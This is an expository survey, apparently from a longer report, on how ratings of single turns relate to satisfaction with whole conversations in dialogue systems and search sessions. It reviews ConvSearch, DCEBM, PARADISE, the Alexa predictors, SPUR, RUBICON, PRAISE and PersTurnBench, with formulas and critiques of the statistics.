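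However, the plain average of all moments did about as well as the peak and the end. This makes sense because the peak and the end are part of the average, and an experience with a good peak and a good end was probably quite good in between. The meta-analysis therefore supports the peak-end rule as a shortcut when only those two ratings are available, but gives no reason to prefer it to the mean when every turn has a rating. Only experiences like A and B, where the two rules disagree, can show which is better.

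Applying the rule to dialogues also requires deciding which turn counts as the end. Many users close with a thank-you, and the system replies that it was happy to help. If that reply counts as the last turn, the rule gives half the weight to a pleasantry. In a study of well-being, Back (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether the peaks and ends were single moments, days or weeks, and on whether the retrospective question was general or specific. Users may therefore weight the ending differently when a survey asks how satisfied they were overall than when it asks whether the answers were accurate.

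The peak-end rule may also fail for long experiences. Miron-Shatz found that people's evaluations of whole days did not follow it. In a study of holidays, happiness during the most memorable 24 hours predicted the overall memory better than the peak or the end did. Consulting an assistant on and off all day may be more like these experiences than like holding a hand in cold water.

One-click ratings pose a different problem because they are either positive or negative, with no single rating more extreme than another. Kang, Daniels and Schweitzer found that, among volunteers given a sequence of hard and easy tasks, runs of hard tasks and a hard task at the end disproportionately influenced whether they quit. Three failures in a row might have a similar effect in a dialogue, but a rule that only counts failures would treat them the same as three failures spread throughout it.

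### Evidence from search sessions

Search researchers faced the same problem before conversational assistants were common. A person searching enters several queries, each with better or worse results, and then judges the search as a whole. Early formulas gave later queries less weight, on the reasoning that rephrasing a query takes effort and so later results are worth less. One of them, session-based discounted cumulated gain, divides the quality of the results for each query $i$ by $\log_4(i+3)$ and adds up the values, so the fifth query counts for two thirds as much as the first. This is a sensible standard for what a search engine should achieve, but users don't necessarily judge their searches this way.

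Jiang and Allan, in *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session*, tested it on 80 search sessions. Twenty people each worked on four tasks for about ten minutes, entering 4.9 queries per session on average. Afterwards they rated how well they had done and how difficult the task was. The researchers measured the quality of each query from judgements of how relevant its results were, so the inputs here are not satisfaction ratings. The table shows Pearson correlations:

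| Quality of | Self-rated performance | Task difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Last query | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Best query | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Worst query | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| All queries, mean | 0.35 | −0.33 |
| All queries, sum | −0.02 | 0.09 |

The sum was useless because it grows with every query, and people who needed many queries tended to think they had done badly. Dividing it by the number of queries fixed this. When Jiang and Allan removed the discount for later queries from the normalised formulas, the correlations barely changed (by at most 0.02).

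The last query looks most important, but 80 sessions are too few to be sure. Its correlation with performance is 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.55, which includes every other figure in that column except the one for the sum. The contrast is clearer for difficulty, but difficulty may affect the last query rather than the reverse, because people who find a task hard may still be entering poor queries when they give up.

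In *Towards Designing Better Session Search Evaluation Metrics* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), laboratory participants completed complex search tasks, judged how useful the documents were, and rated their satisfaction with each query and with the whole session. Satisfaction with a session was highly correlated with the most recent queries, while satisfaction with a single query mainly followed the most useful document the person had clicked. People thus seem to combine their impressions differently within a query than across a session.

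A second laboratory study, *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2019), used hierarchical linear models, which separate differences between sessions from differences between the queries in a session. The last query again had the strongest link with overall satisfaction. The study also found that satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session. A user may give a 4 out of relief after two failures, or out of mild disappointment after two perfect answers, but aggregation rules treat the two ratings as equal.

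Later researchers developed formulas to account for both effects. *Cascade or Recency* (2020) combines a model of which results people look at, in which attention fades, with a model of how their impressions accumulate, in which later queries count more. The influence of the two effects varied greatly with task difficulty and complexity, and the paper recommends different parameters for different types of task. Wicaksono (2020), in *Modelling Search and Session Effectiveness*, found that weights based on both a query's position and its quality predicted session satisfaction better than weights based on position alone.

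In *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation*, Chen, Dou and Mao (2024) object to weighted formulas because they take the sequence of queries as given, when a better system might have made the later queries unnecessary. Someone who searches for "Java" and a minute later for "Java Project" would have been better off if the first search had shown the projects. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the session as one long query and divide its score by that of an ideal session, in which all the relevant documents come first.

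The objection also applies to dialogues, because both the last-turn rule and the mean can ignore length. If an assistant fixes the printer in its first reply, the dialogue has one turn, rated 5. The last-turn rule gives dialogue B the same score, although its user first received four poorer replies. The mean distinguishes these two dialogues, but it gives five replies rated 4 the same score as one reply rated 4, even if the user had only one question and the assistant took five turns to answer it.

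### Late turns in dialogues

Two studies of dialogues also found that late turns count for more. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, crowdworkers chatted with a system until each side had written six messages. They marked every reply as it came, noting whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and rated the system from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers then fitted a regression,

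$$R = b_0 + b_1 r_1 + b_2 r_2 + \dots + b_6 r_6,$$

where $R$ is the final rating, $r_n$ is the average of the marks for reply $n$, and the coefficient $b_n$ shows how strongly that reply is related to the final rating. The coefficients tended to be larger for later replies, in about 270 conversations with four systems. The paper suggests that workers may have remembered the latest replies best.

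Greetings are another possible reason. They make up most of the first few lines of such chats and, according to the same paper, are hard to judge. If every system greets the user adequately, ratings of the first reply contain little information, and its coefficient will be small even if workers remember the reply perfectly.

In the first study by Siro and colleagues, raters of film conversations gave more weight to a successful suggestion in the final turn than to the turns before it. About 11% of the comments explaining an overall rating mentioned success in the last interaction, such as a good film recommendation at the very end. A conversation about which film to watch has usually achieved its purpose once the user accepts a suggestion, so the final turn shows how the task turned out. Even a rater who remembered every turn perfectly would therefore give it extra weight.

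### ConvSearch

The main evidence for the opposite pattern comes from ConvSearch, the data set of 1,131 conversations that Chu and colleagues collected from 51 users over 45 days in the winter of 2021–22. Users brought their own questions. Twenty-five people played the AI system, and whoever was free looked up the answers with ordinary search engines. Only the user could end a conversation. Most conversations had roughly three replies.

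Users differ in how generously they rate, so Chu and colleagues paired only dialogues from the same user, one rated in the top two of five grades and one in the bottom three. They tested whether an aggregation rule could identify the higher-rated dialogue from the turn ratings alone. Guessing would be right half the time. They drew ten test sets of 767 pairs each and averaged the results.

To find out which turns matter most, they used weights of the form

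$$w_n = \lambda \, \frac{e^{a(\theta_n - \tau)^2}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{a(\theta_m - \tau)^2}} + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{N}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is some feature of turn $n$, such as its position. The first part is a curve that can rise, fall or bend, depending on $a$ and $\tau$. The second part gives every turn the same weight, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. With so many settings to try, even a meaningless feature could improve the predictions by luck, so the researchers also ran the procedure with random numbers as the feature. Position, the rating itself and the length of the reply all gave better predictions than the random numbers did. Position helped most, and predictions improved when the early turns had more weight.

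The effect was small, however. The table shows how often each method picked the right dialogue:

| Method | From third parties' turn ratings | From users' own turn ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, medians | 64.6% | 86.3% |
| Position weights, medians | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| Equal weights, means | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Position weights, means | 68.0% | 87.8% |
| Best weighted formula, with extra cues | 69.6% | 88.3% |
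| DCEBM (explained below) | 70.1% | 86.9% |

"Medians" and "means" refer to how the researchers merged several scores for one turn, which came either from three raters or from consecutive agent messages. The best weighted formula also replaced the five grades with 1, 4, 4, 20 and 60, values found by search, so the step from "satisfied" to "highly satisfied" was larger than all the other steps combined. The extra cues were dialogue length and the position of very short replies.

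For users' own ratings, position weights added about one percentage point, or roughly eight of the 767 pairs. Chu and colleagues tested all the methods against equal weights with medians, and none was significantly better for users' own ratings. Position weights alone were not significantly better for third parties' ratings either. ConvSearch is therefore weak evidence for a primacy effect, but it is evidence against a strong recency effect in dialogues of this kind.

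The choice of rater mattered far more than the choice of weights. The formula picked the right dialogue about 86 to 88% of the time with users' own turn ratings, and about 65 to 70% with third parties' ratings. Part of this gap may come from the procedure. Users rated the whole dialogue immediately after rating every turn, and the researchers suspect that they drew on those turn ratings. Turn ratings could well be less closely related to the overall rating when users haven't rated each turn first.

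### A model of patience and satisfaction

Third parties matched users somewhat better on turns than on whole dialogues. When a user had given two items different grades, the third parties' merged ratings put the items in the same order as the user's for 74% of pairs of turns and 71% of pairs of dialogues. This advantage isn't robust, since comparing the items separately for each rater and then merging the results puts dialogues slightly ahead, at 77% to 74%. Turns still did better in most of the comparisons, which Chu and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of judging a whole dialogue.

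This suggested that researchers could estimate users' overall satisfaction without asking them, by combining third-party ratings of turns with information about what users did. The resulting dialog continuation or ending behavior model (DCEBM) works in four steps.

First, it assumes that after each turn a user goes on only if she still has patience and doesn't yet have what she wants. If $p_n$ is the probability that she is still patient after turn $n$ and $s_n$ the probability that she is already satisfied, then

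$$P(\text{continue after turn } n) = p_n(1 - s_n).$$

Second, the model calculates both probabilities from the preceding turns. In the most accurate version, satisfaction depends on the turns' ratings and lengths, and patience depends on their lengths and positions. A turn's influence on satisfaction is multiplied by $e^{-\gamma}$ with each later turn, but its influence on patience does not fade.

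Third, the researchers fit the model to the points at which users stopped. Suppose that, in a dialogue of three turns, the model gives $p = 0.9, 0.8, 0.7$ and $s = 0.2, 0.5, 0.8$. The probability of continuing is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 after the first turn and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 after the second. The probability of stopping after the third is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. Multiplying these three figures gives the probability of the whole pattern, about 0.25. The fitting procedure looks for the settings that make such products as large as possible over all dialogues. This step needs only a record of when each dialogue ended, not ratings of whole dialogues.

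Fourth, the model predicts overall satisfaction by mixing the patience left at the end with the satisfaction at every point:

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,p_N + \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta^{\,n-1} s_n}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta^{\,n-1}}.$$

If $\beta$ is below 1, early points count for more. (The published formula multiplies by the sum of the weights instead of dividing by it, which is probably a misprint.)

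With third parties' turn ratings, the model picked the right dialogue 70.1% of the time, significantly more often than equal weights did (64.6%). It also did better than the third parties' own ratings of whole dialogues. Those were right 64.6% of the time at first and 69.0% after the raters met to settle their disagreements, which is expensive. With users' own turn ratings, the model had no clear advantage over a simple average. An outsider can infer something about a user's opinion from the point at which she stops, but her own ratings probably contain most of that information already.

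The model's weakness is that users leave both when they are satisfied and when they have lost patience, and it can distinguish these cases only through its assumptions about which features affect patience and which affect satisfaction. The relationship between length and satisfaction also differs between settings. In ConvSearch, satisfied users had longer dialogues, with 3.15 replies on average against 2.62, perhaps because good answers prompted further questions. In Jiang and Allan's search sessions, more queries were associated with worse self-rated performance. A model trained on ConvSearch to associate longer dialogues with satisfaction would overrate customer-service calls that are long because callers have to repeat themselves.

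### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain their results.

| Study | Task | Source of the turn or query scores | What counted for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* | Small talk, six replies | Users, during the chat | Later replies |
| Siro and colleagues | Choosing a film | Third parties, from transcripts | The final turn |
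| Liu and colleagues (2018 and 2019) | Complex searches | Users | The latest queries |
| Jiang and Allan | Search tasks of about ten minutes | Relevance of the results | The last and worst queries, by a small margin |
| Chu and colleagues | Users' own questions, about three replies | Users and third parties, after the dialogue | Early turns, by a small margin |

The task is probably the most important difference. In a complex search or a conversation about films, people work towards a result that arrives near the end, if at all. A ConvSearch user typically asked her main question at the start. Later questions could be follow-ups inspired by an answer, such as where to buy a book the agent just recommended. If the first answer was bad, a good answer to a side question wouldn't make up for it. On this view, people give most weight to the turns that decide whether they get what they came for,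 and the task determines when those turns occur. The findings of *Cascade or Recency* about difficulty and complexity fit this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly.

The recency effect also depends on the length of the dialogue. A user rating a dialogue with three replies can easily remember the first one, so any recency effect should be small, but after thirty replies she may not remember the early ones well.

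The rating method could also explain the difference. ConvSearch users reviewed the whole dialogue turn by turn just before giving the overall rating, which would have refreshed their memory of the beginning. An experiment by Garbinsky, Morewedge and Shiv suggests that such a reminder can give the beginning more weight. People who ate a small portion of crisps remembered the last one better than the first, and their enjoyment of the last one better predicted how much they recalled enjoying the snack. When the researchers showed people their own ratings of the first bite, the first bite counted as much as the last. The crowdworkers in the small-talk study had no such review, and they gave more weight to the latest replies in their final ratings. But the film raters scored selected replies immediately before the whole dialogue and still gave more weight to the final turn. So a review may weaken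 a recency effect but not remove it when the outcome comes at the end.

An experiment could separate these explanations. The cold-water and colonoscopy researchers changed only the ending, whereas the studies in the table analysed dialogues and searches without altering them. Researchers could use a dialogue with five independent requests, place the same faulty reply first for half of the users and last for the other half, and compare the overall ratings. Because the requests are independent, the position of the fault does not affect the outcome, so any difference in ratings would come from memory or attention. Repeating the experiment with five steps towards one goal would show how much the task adds to that difference.

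### Testing a rule on new ratings

A company that has both turn ratings and dialogue ratings can test the rules on its own users. The pair method from ConvSearch suits this well because a user's general strictness cancels out. The company should choose the weights on one group of users, then test them against the plain mean on another group. Models can also learn the weights from data, as the Alexa models do with attention weights, but the learned weights need the same test.

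Detecting a small improvement takes a lot of data. Suppose two rules disagree on 5% of pairs and the better rule is right in 60% of those. Its accuracy is one percentage point higher, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 3,900 independent pairs. A more efficient approach is to find dialogues like A and B, on which the rules disagree, and collect more overall ratings for those.

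If a rule for combining turn ratings works much better for users who rated the turns first than for users who rated the whole dialogue first, part of its success comes from the order of the questions. When turn ratings are voluntary, the last rating may not belong to the last turn, and a last-turn rule can make a system look better than it is because positive ratings cluster at the end of chats.

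## Predicting both ratings automatically

Aggregation rules need a rating for every turn, but most conversations receive no ratings from users or third parties. A company can have people rate a sample of its conversations and train a model to estimate ratings for the rest. The model can estimate a rating for each turn, for the whole dialogue, or both.

### PARADISE

An early and widely used method predicts satisfaction with the whole dialogue. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, assume that users are satisfied if the system completes the task without costing them much effort. To measure success, they list the information that has to change hands. A train enquiry needs four items: the departure city, the arrival city, the time of day and the time of the train. They compare what the caller and the system communicated with the correct answers, and correct the match for chance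 with kappa, the statistic that also measures agreement between raters. The costs $c_i$ can be anything the system should keep low, such as the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings. The formula is

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i), \qquad \mathcal{N}(x) = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sigma_x}.$$

The function $\mathcal{N}$ expresses each measure as the number of standard deviations it is above or below its average, which puts all the measures on the same scale. Callers answer a survey after the dialogue, and a linear regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict their satisfaction. The formula can then estimate satisfaction without a survey.

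Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data from 16 callers and two train information systems. One system is more successful (an average kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.66), but its callers need an average of 27 repair utterances, compared with 10 for the other system. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so the less successful system gets the higher overall score. On this scale, where 0 is average, a caller who gets the right train scores 0.83 with ten repair utterances and 1.43 with almost none.

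The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in satisfaction, but only because the data are invented. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applies the method to data from people who used TOOT, a real train information system. The most significant predictor was how well the system recognised speech, followed by task success (weight 0.33) and elapsed time (−0.14).

PARADISE can't score individual turns, because its regression is trained on only one satisfaction score per dialogue. Walker and colleagues do apply the formula to parts of a dialogue, such as all the utterances that settle the departure city. This assumes that the weights for whole dialogues also hold for their parts, an assumption they say needs testing. A part can be as short as one question and answer, or it can span many turns. A single turn in the middle of a longer part has no value for success, because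 a system that has just asked when the caller wants to leave has neither succeeded nor failed.

The weights also don't transfer reliably. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), when researchers trained the regression on one system and tested it on another, the predictions were much better for TOOT than for a system called ANNIE. The method also failed to distinguish between different groups of users.

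### The Alexa models

The Alexa researchers predicted both ratings. In 2019, Bodigutla and colleagues trained models on 30,500 turns that third parties had labeled for Response Quality (RQ). The best model used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.79 with the labels.

Some inputs were specific to Alexa. One came from searching the system's reply for apologies and refusals such as "sorry, I don't know how to do that". Without this input, the correlation for an application that was not in the training data fell from 0.67 to 0.50. A system that words its refusals differently would need a new list of phrases.

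The researchers then predicted users' ratings of whole dialogues from features of the last turn and averages over all turns. With these features, the gradient boosting model correctly classified 68% of dialogues as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Adding the average predicted turn rating raised this to 79%.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks. A simpler linear model already reached 73% without the turn ratings, so adding them raised the best result from any model by only six points. With them, the linear model reached 78%. The correlation between the gradient boosting model's predictions and the users' ratings barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.60. The test set contained only about 100 dialogues, and the data came from ten users. Still, all four types of model improved on every measure, so predicted turn ratings probably contain useful information about the overall rating.

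In 2020, Bodigutla and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network. They used the 3,129 dialogues and 20,167 turns described earlier, which came from two systems. System A processes a request in separate stages, such as speech recognition and identifying the request, while system B uses a single neural network after speech recognition.

For each turn, the model receives the user's request and the system's reply as embeddings, which are lists of 512 numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. It also receives up to 15 other features, including:

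- how confident the speech recogniser was
- whether the user interrupted the system
- how similar the request is to the user's next one, since people often rephrase a request that failed
- how similar the reply is to the request and to the previous reply
- how many seconds passed before the user spoke again
- how often people ask about this topic

The turn predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads the turns in order and carries information from one to the next. It outputs a rating between 1 and 5 for each turn, and training reduces the squared difference between this rating and the expert's RQ label. The correlation between predictions and labels was 0.76 on test dialogues from both systems, compared with 0.74 for gradient boosting.

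The LSTM's advantage was clearer for dissatisfied turns, those rated below 3. The F1 score for detecting these turns rose from 0.72 to 0.78, a statistically significant improvement. F1 combines the share of dissatisfied turns that a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

A second model predicts turn ratings and the dialogue rating together. It runs after the dialogue has ended, so it can read the dialogue in both directions. It predicts the dialogue rating from a weighted mean of the predicted turn ratings and a numerical summary of the whole dialogue. The network calculates new weights, called attention weights, for each dialogue, whereas the aggregation rules in the previous section use fixed formulas.

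### Learning how noisy the labels are

The joint model learns from experts' ratings of turns and users' ratings of dialogues. Bodigutla and colleagues expected the users' ratings to be noisier, so they let the model learn how much weight to give each kind of error. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{2\sigma_t^2} + \frac{\mathcal{L}_d}{2\sigma_d^2} + \log \sigma_t + \log \sigma_d,$$

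where $\mathcal{L}_t$ and $\mathcal{L}_d$ are the mean squared errors for turns and dialogues, and $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ are the noise levels that the model learns. A high noise level reduces the weight of the corresponding error. The logarithms stop the model from simply declaring all labels infinitely noisy and ignoring them.

For a fixed error $\mathcal{L}_t$, the expression is lowest when

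$$-\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\sigma_t^3} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \mathcal{L}_t.$$

The learned noise level is therefore the model's average squared error. In the Alexa data, the noise level was 1.2 times as high for dialogues as for turns, so an error on a turn rating counted 1.2 times as much as an equally large error on a dialogue rating.

Bodigutla and colleagues interpret the ratio as showing that dialogue ratings vary more. But the noise level includes everything the model fails to predict. A user may have clicked the wrong number, rated generously, or had a good reason for the rating that the model missed. The model also had far fewer dialogue ratings than turn ratings to learn from. The ratio is useful for balancing the two errors during training, but it doesn't measure how careless users are.

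### Whether bad turns count more

The joint model's predictions correlated with users' dialogue ratings at 0.70. The benchmark, a gradient boosting model whose inputs included the plain average of the predicted turn ratings, reached 0.63. Bodigutla and colleagues hypothesised that users don't give every success or failure equal weight, and report that the model gave dissatisfactory turns more weight than satisfactory ones.

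Their main example is a 12-turn conversation in which a user asks about the film *Hustlers*, gets the wrong soundtrack and then fails to find a cinema showing it. The attention weights favour the bad turns, but they range only from 0.073 to 0.090, and equal weights would be 0.083. The weighted mean of the predicted turn ratings is 2.54, while the plain mean is 2.65. Both means classify the dialogue as unsatisfactory because they are below 3. If each turn with a predicted rating below 3 counted double, the mean would be 2.21.

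Weights this similar can't explain the cases that motivated the model. In the *Hustlers* conversation, the largest ratio between weights was 1.23. Giving the last turn of the cab example from the first section 1.23 times the weight of the others would lower the average turn rating only from 3.7 to 3.5, while the dialogue scored 1. Because the joint model also uses its summary of the whole dialogue, it might still predict a low rating, and its attention weights don't show how much each turn influenced the prediction. Recovering turn ratings from an overall score requires other methods.

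The improvement from 0.63 to 0.70 is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.57 to 0.69 and 0.64 to 0.76). Bodigutla and colleagues don't report the difference as significant, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, especially when both are tested on the same dialogues. On system B alone, the benchmark scored higher than the joint model (0.70 versus 0.65), but the researchers consider that comparison inconclusive because there were only 96 test dialogues.

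Even if the improvement is real, attention may not be the cause. The joint model also differs from the benchmark in its network, its embeddings and its training on both ratings at once. A network with the embeddings but without attention or joint training reached 0.66. Another network that applied attention to the turns themselves did worse, at 0.59. To isolate the effect of attention, the researchers would have to replace the attention weights in the joint model with equal ones and leave everything else unchanged.

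Errors in the predicted turn ratings can affect the predicted dialogue rating more than the attention weights do. In an example dialogue about a restaurant booking, the user rated the dialogue 4 overall, but the model predicted 2.3. Bodigutla and colleagues attribute the difference to a generous user. However, the user ended the dialogue by saying "ok" and "stop", and the system correctly stayed silent. The experts gave both turns a 4, while the model predicted 1.0 and 1.5. With the experts' ratings, the average over all the turns would have been about 3.5, with or without the attention weights, so these two predictions caused much of the error.

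### Rubrics written by language models

Language models can also predict satisfaction by looking for specific signs in the text. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, call their method SPUR. It uses the language model GPT-4 in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a conversation and its label and gives up to three reasons why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied.
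2. It condenses the reasons from many conversations into a rubric with ten signs of satisfaction and ten signs of dissatisfaction.
3. For each new conversation, it decides which signs are present and scores each of them from 1 to 10 for its likely effect on the user's overall satisfaction. Absent signs score 0.

The final score is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i - \sum_{j=1}^{10} d_j,$$

where $s_i$ and $d_j$ are the scores for the signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. For example, a user might thank the assistant (8) and ask an interested follow-up question (4), but also correct a factual mistake (5). The conversation then scores 12 − 5 = 7, and a developer can see exactly where the 7 comes from.

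Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and on three collections of task-oriented dialogues, two about bookings and similar services and one about films. SPUR had the highest F1 score on all four, by 0.7 to 8.0 points out of 100. On the Copilot data, it scored 75.4 with about 400 training conversations, while a simple regression on embeddings scored 73.3. Rubrics also need to fit the system, since on the three task-oriented collections, rubrics learned from the same collection scored 13% higher on average than the Copilot rubric.

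SPUR's labels describe whole conversations, but none of them comes from asking someone to rate the whole conversation. In the Copilot data, the label is a thumbs rating of a single reply. If the traveller in the first section had clicked thumbs up on the letter about her surname, SPUR would have treated the entire conversation as satisfying, even though she gave it a 1. In the other three collections, third parties rated each turn, and Lin and colleagues merged these ratings into one label, so those results also depend on how they combined the turns.

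Later methods differ in the level they predict:

| Method | What the label describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SPUR, Copilot data | Whole conversation | A user's thumbs rating of one reply |
| SPUR, other data | Whole conversation | Third parties' turn ratings, merged |
| RUBICON | Whole conversation | Positive or negative label |
| PRAISE | One turn | Third parties' turn ratings |

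Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024), in *RUBICON*, argue that SPUR works less well when users show no reaction, since many of its signs are compliments, complaints or rephrased questions. They studied 100 conversations in which programmers asked an assistant for help with code errors. Their rubrics include signs of progress on the task, such as whether the assistant provided code as a solution. The method generates a large pool of possible signs and keeps those that best separate good conversations from bad ones. It classified 84% of conversations with a precision above 0.9, leaving the rest undecided. It therefore finds clear cases well, but the undecided 16% may include many conversations that people would also find hard to judge.

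*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) moves to predicting satisfaction with single turns. Its method, PRAISE, uses a language model to propose signs of how satisfied a user is, such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly", and to write example sentences for each. The system measures how closely a user's message resembles these examples, and a simple statistical model uses the results to predict whether the user is satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. PRAISE reached F1 scores of 57 to 64 out of 100 on the same three collections.

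SPUR scored only 32 to 42 in that test. Kim and colleagues suggest that a method for whole conversations may not suit single turns. SPUR was also at a disadvantage because it predicts only satisfaction and dissatisfaction, so the researchers had to define a range of its scores as neutral. PRAISE uses the user's latest message, but the third parties in these collections rated satisfaction before seeing that message. If the user then complained about something the third parties had overlooked, a correct prediction by PRAISE could be marked wrong.

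Some rubrics rate a single reply in the context of the whole conversation. *BoRP* (2026) instructs a language model to compare high-scoring and low-scoring conversations and write a five-point scale for the last reply, given the full dialogue. The output is a turn rating. Anyone using a rubric-based score should check whether its labels describe a turn or a whole dialogue, since a turn rating can also be based on the full conversation.

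### PersTurnBench: predicting a particular person's ratings

Users can disagree about the same reply, so a predictor that has no information about the user has limited accuracy. PersTurnBench, published by Wang and colleagues in May 2026, tests whether a user's earlier ratings improve prediction. The main test covers 90 Chinese-speaking users and 6,474 turns. Users planned recipes, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill with an assistant. After each conversation, they filled in a questionnaire rating every reply from 1 to 5.

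The evaluator predicts a user's ratings for one kind of task from the same user's conversations about the other kinds. A language model compares the replies that the user rated 3, 4 and 5 and writes a short summary of how they differ. For example, one user might require prices before giving a 4, while another is happy with general ideas. The model then uses this summary to predict the user's score for a new reply.

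A final step, called calibration, adjusts the scores to the user's habits. If a user has given 10% of past replies a 3, 30% a 4 and 60% a 5, then out of ten new replies, the one with the lowest predicted score gets a 3, the next three get a 4 and the other six get a 5. This corrects for generous and strict users, but it assumes the new replies are about as good as the old ones. If an update makes an assistant much worse, this form of calibration will hide the decline. To compare assistants, Wang and colleagues use a variant that converts scores with a fixed reference set.

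The table shows how well different methods matched users' own ratings. The last column is the F1 score for dissatisfied turns, which here include those rated 3.

| Method | Pearson correlation | F1, dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Language model with a rubric for the task | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Language model without examples | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Language model with a few examples | 0.19 | 0.27 |
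| Language model with a general evaluation rubric | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Reusing the user's rating of a similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Language model with the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Scores from generic judges, which had no information about the user, correlated with the ratings at 0.13 to 0.21. The evaluator with the user's history reached 0.36, but reusing the user's rating of a similar past reply gave 0.33. Much of the improvement in correlation may therefore come from information about whether a user rates generously or strictly. Finding turns where the user was dissatisfied requires more than this information, and the evaluator had a much clearer advantage on that task (0.37 against 0.24).

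Users were dissatisfied with about 16% of the turns in the full collection. If the share was similar in the test, a baseline program that marked every turn as dissatisfied would get an F1 score of about 0.27, which is at least as high as the scores of all the generic judges except the SPUR-style rubric.

All the language model judges in the table ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, so judges using stronger models may do better. On a subset of 20 users, the evaluator that used the user's history reached 0.34 with Qwen3-8B and 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4-mini without the history, so the results don't show how much of the gap a better generic judge could close.

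The evaluator is also less reliable at explaining a low rating than at detecting one. It gave missing detail as the reason too often. In one case, it criticised an answer about an anniversary gift for ignoring preferences about travel and language learning that came from the user's other conversations.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict dialogue ratings, using a separate collection of 584 sessions that users had rated as a whole. The best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with those ratings. The collection had no user profiles or turn ratings, so the lower figure doesn't show that dialogue ratings are inherently harder to predict.

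The benchmark uses the evaluator to compare assistants. Each assistant writes a reply at the same 300 points in past conversations, and the evaluator predicts the user's rating. The average predicted ratings ranged from 4.43 for minimax-m2.7 to 4.81 for kimi-k2.6. The published confidence intervals account for differences between users but not for the evaluator's errors. If the evaluator rates detailed replies too highly, for example, it will overrate assistants that write them, and adding more users won't correct this. Wang and colleagues recommend the benchmark for preliminary screening and advise against using it instead of asking users.

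### Expert labels and users' own labels

The Alexa turn model's 0.76 and PersTurnBench's 0.36 measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that prediction has become worse. The Alexa labels came from experts who followed written rules, while the PersTurnBench labels came from the users themselves, who had their own standards and knew things about their needs that they may never have typed.

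A high correlation with experts says surprisingly little about users. Let $r_{me}$ be the correlation between model and experts, and $r_{eu}$ the correlation between experts and users. The correlation between model and users, $r_{mu}$, must then lie in the range

$$r_{me}r_{eu} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{me}^2)(1-r_{eu}^2)}.$$

In the eight-user Alexa study described earlier, $r_{eu}$ was 0.76, the same as the turn model's correlation with the experts. If both figures applied to the same turns, $r_{mu}$ could be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.00. It would be 0.58 if the model's errors were unrelated to the experts' errors, but a model that learns from experts may also copy their mistakes about users. Finding the actual value requires testing the model against users' own ratings.

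The source of the labels is probably not the only reason for the gap, because the Alexa dialogue model reached a correlation of 0.70 with users' own ratings. Those users had fixed goals, and many failures were obvious, such as a system that didn't recognise the name of a cinema. In PersTurnBench, most replies were good enough for a 4 or a 5, and which of the two a user gave may depend on taste. Correlations also tend to be lower when most ratings are close together.

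Users' explicit feedback and annotators' labels can complement each other. Explicit feedback comes directly from the user but is rare, while annotators can label any conversation the company chooses. *Large scale hybrid approach for predicting user satisfaction with conversational agents* describes an Alexa system that combines explicit feedback with two models, one trained on such feedback and the other on annotators' labels.

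### How to validate a predictor

No dialogue should have turns in both the training data and the test data. Otherwise, the predictor can match the topic and the user's mood to turns from training, which makes the test too easy. Bodigutla and colleagues avoided this in 2020 by assigning whole dialogues to either training or testing.

The split did not separate users, however, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. A model may then learn that someone who often asks about films in a certain way gives high ratings, which does not help it predict the ratings of new users. A second test should therefore hold out all the dialogues of some users. Testing on known users is legitimate for an evaluator that relies on a user's past ratings, as in PersTurnBench, but the result applies only to people who have already rated something.

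Predictors also need a separate test on new subjects. When the Alexa turn model was trained without dialogues from a new film-booking application, its predictions correlated with expert labels at 0.55. Training on 10% of the application's 450 dialogues raised the correlation to 0.67, and 60% raised it to 0.74. A company that adds a new function should therefore rate a few dozen dialogues before trusting the old predictor.

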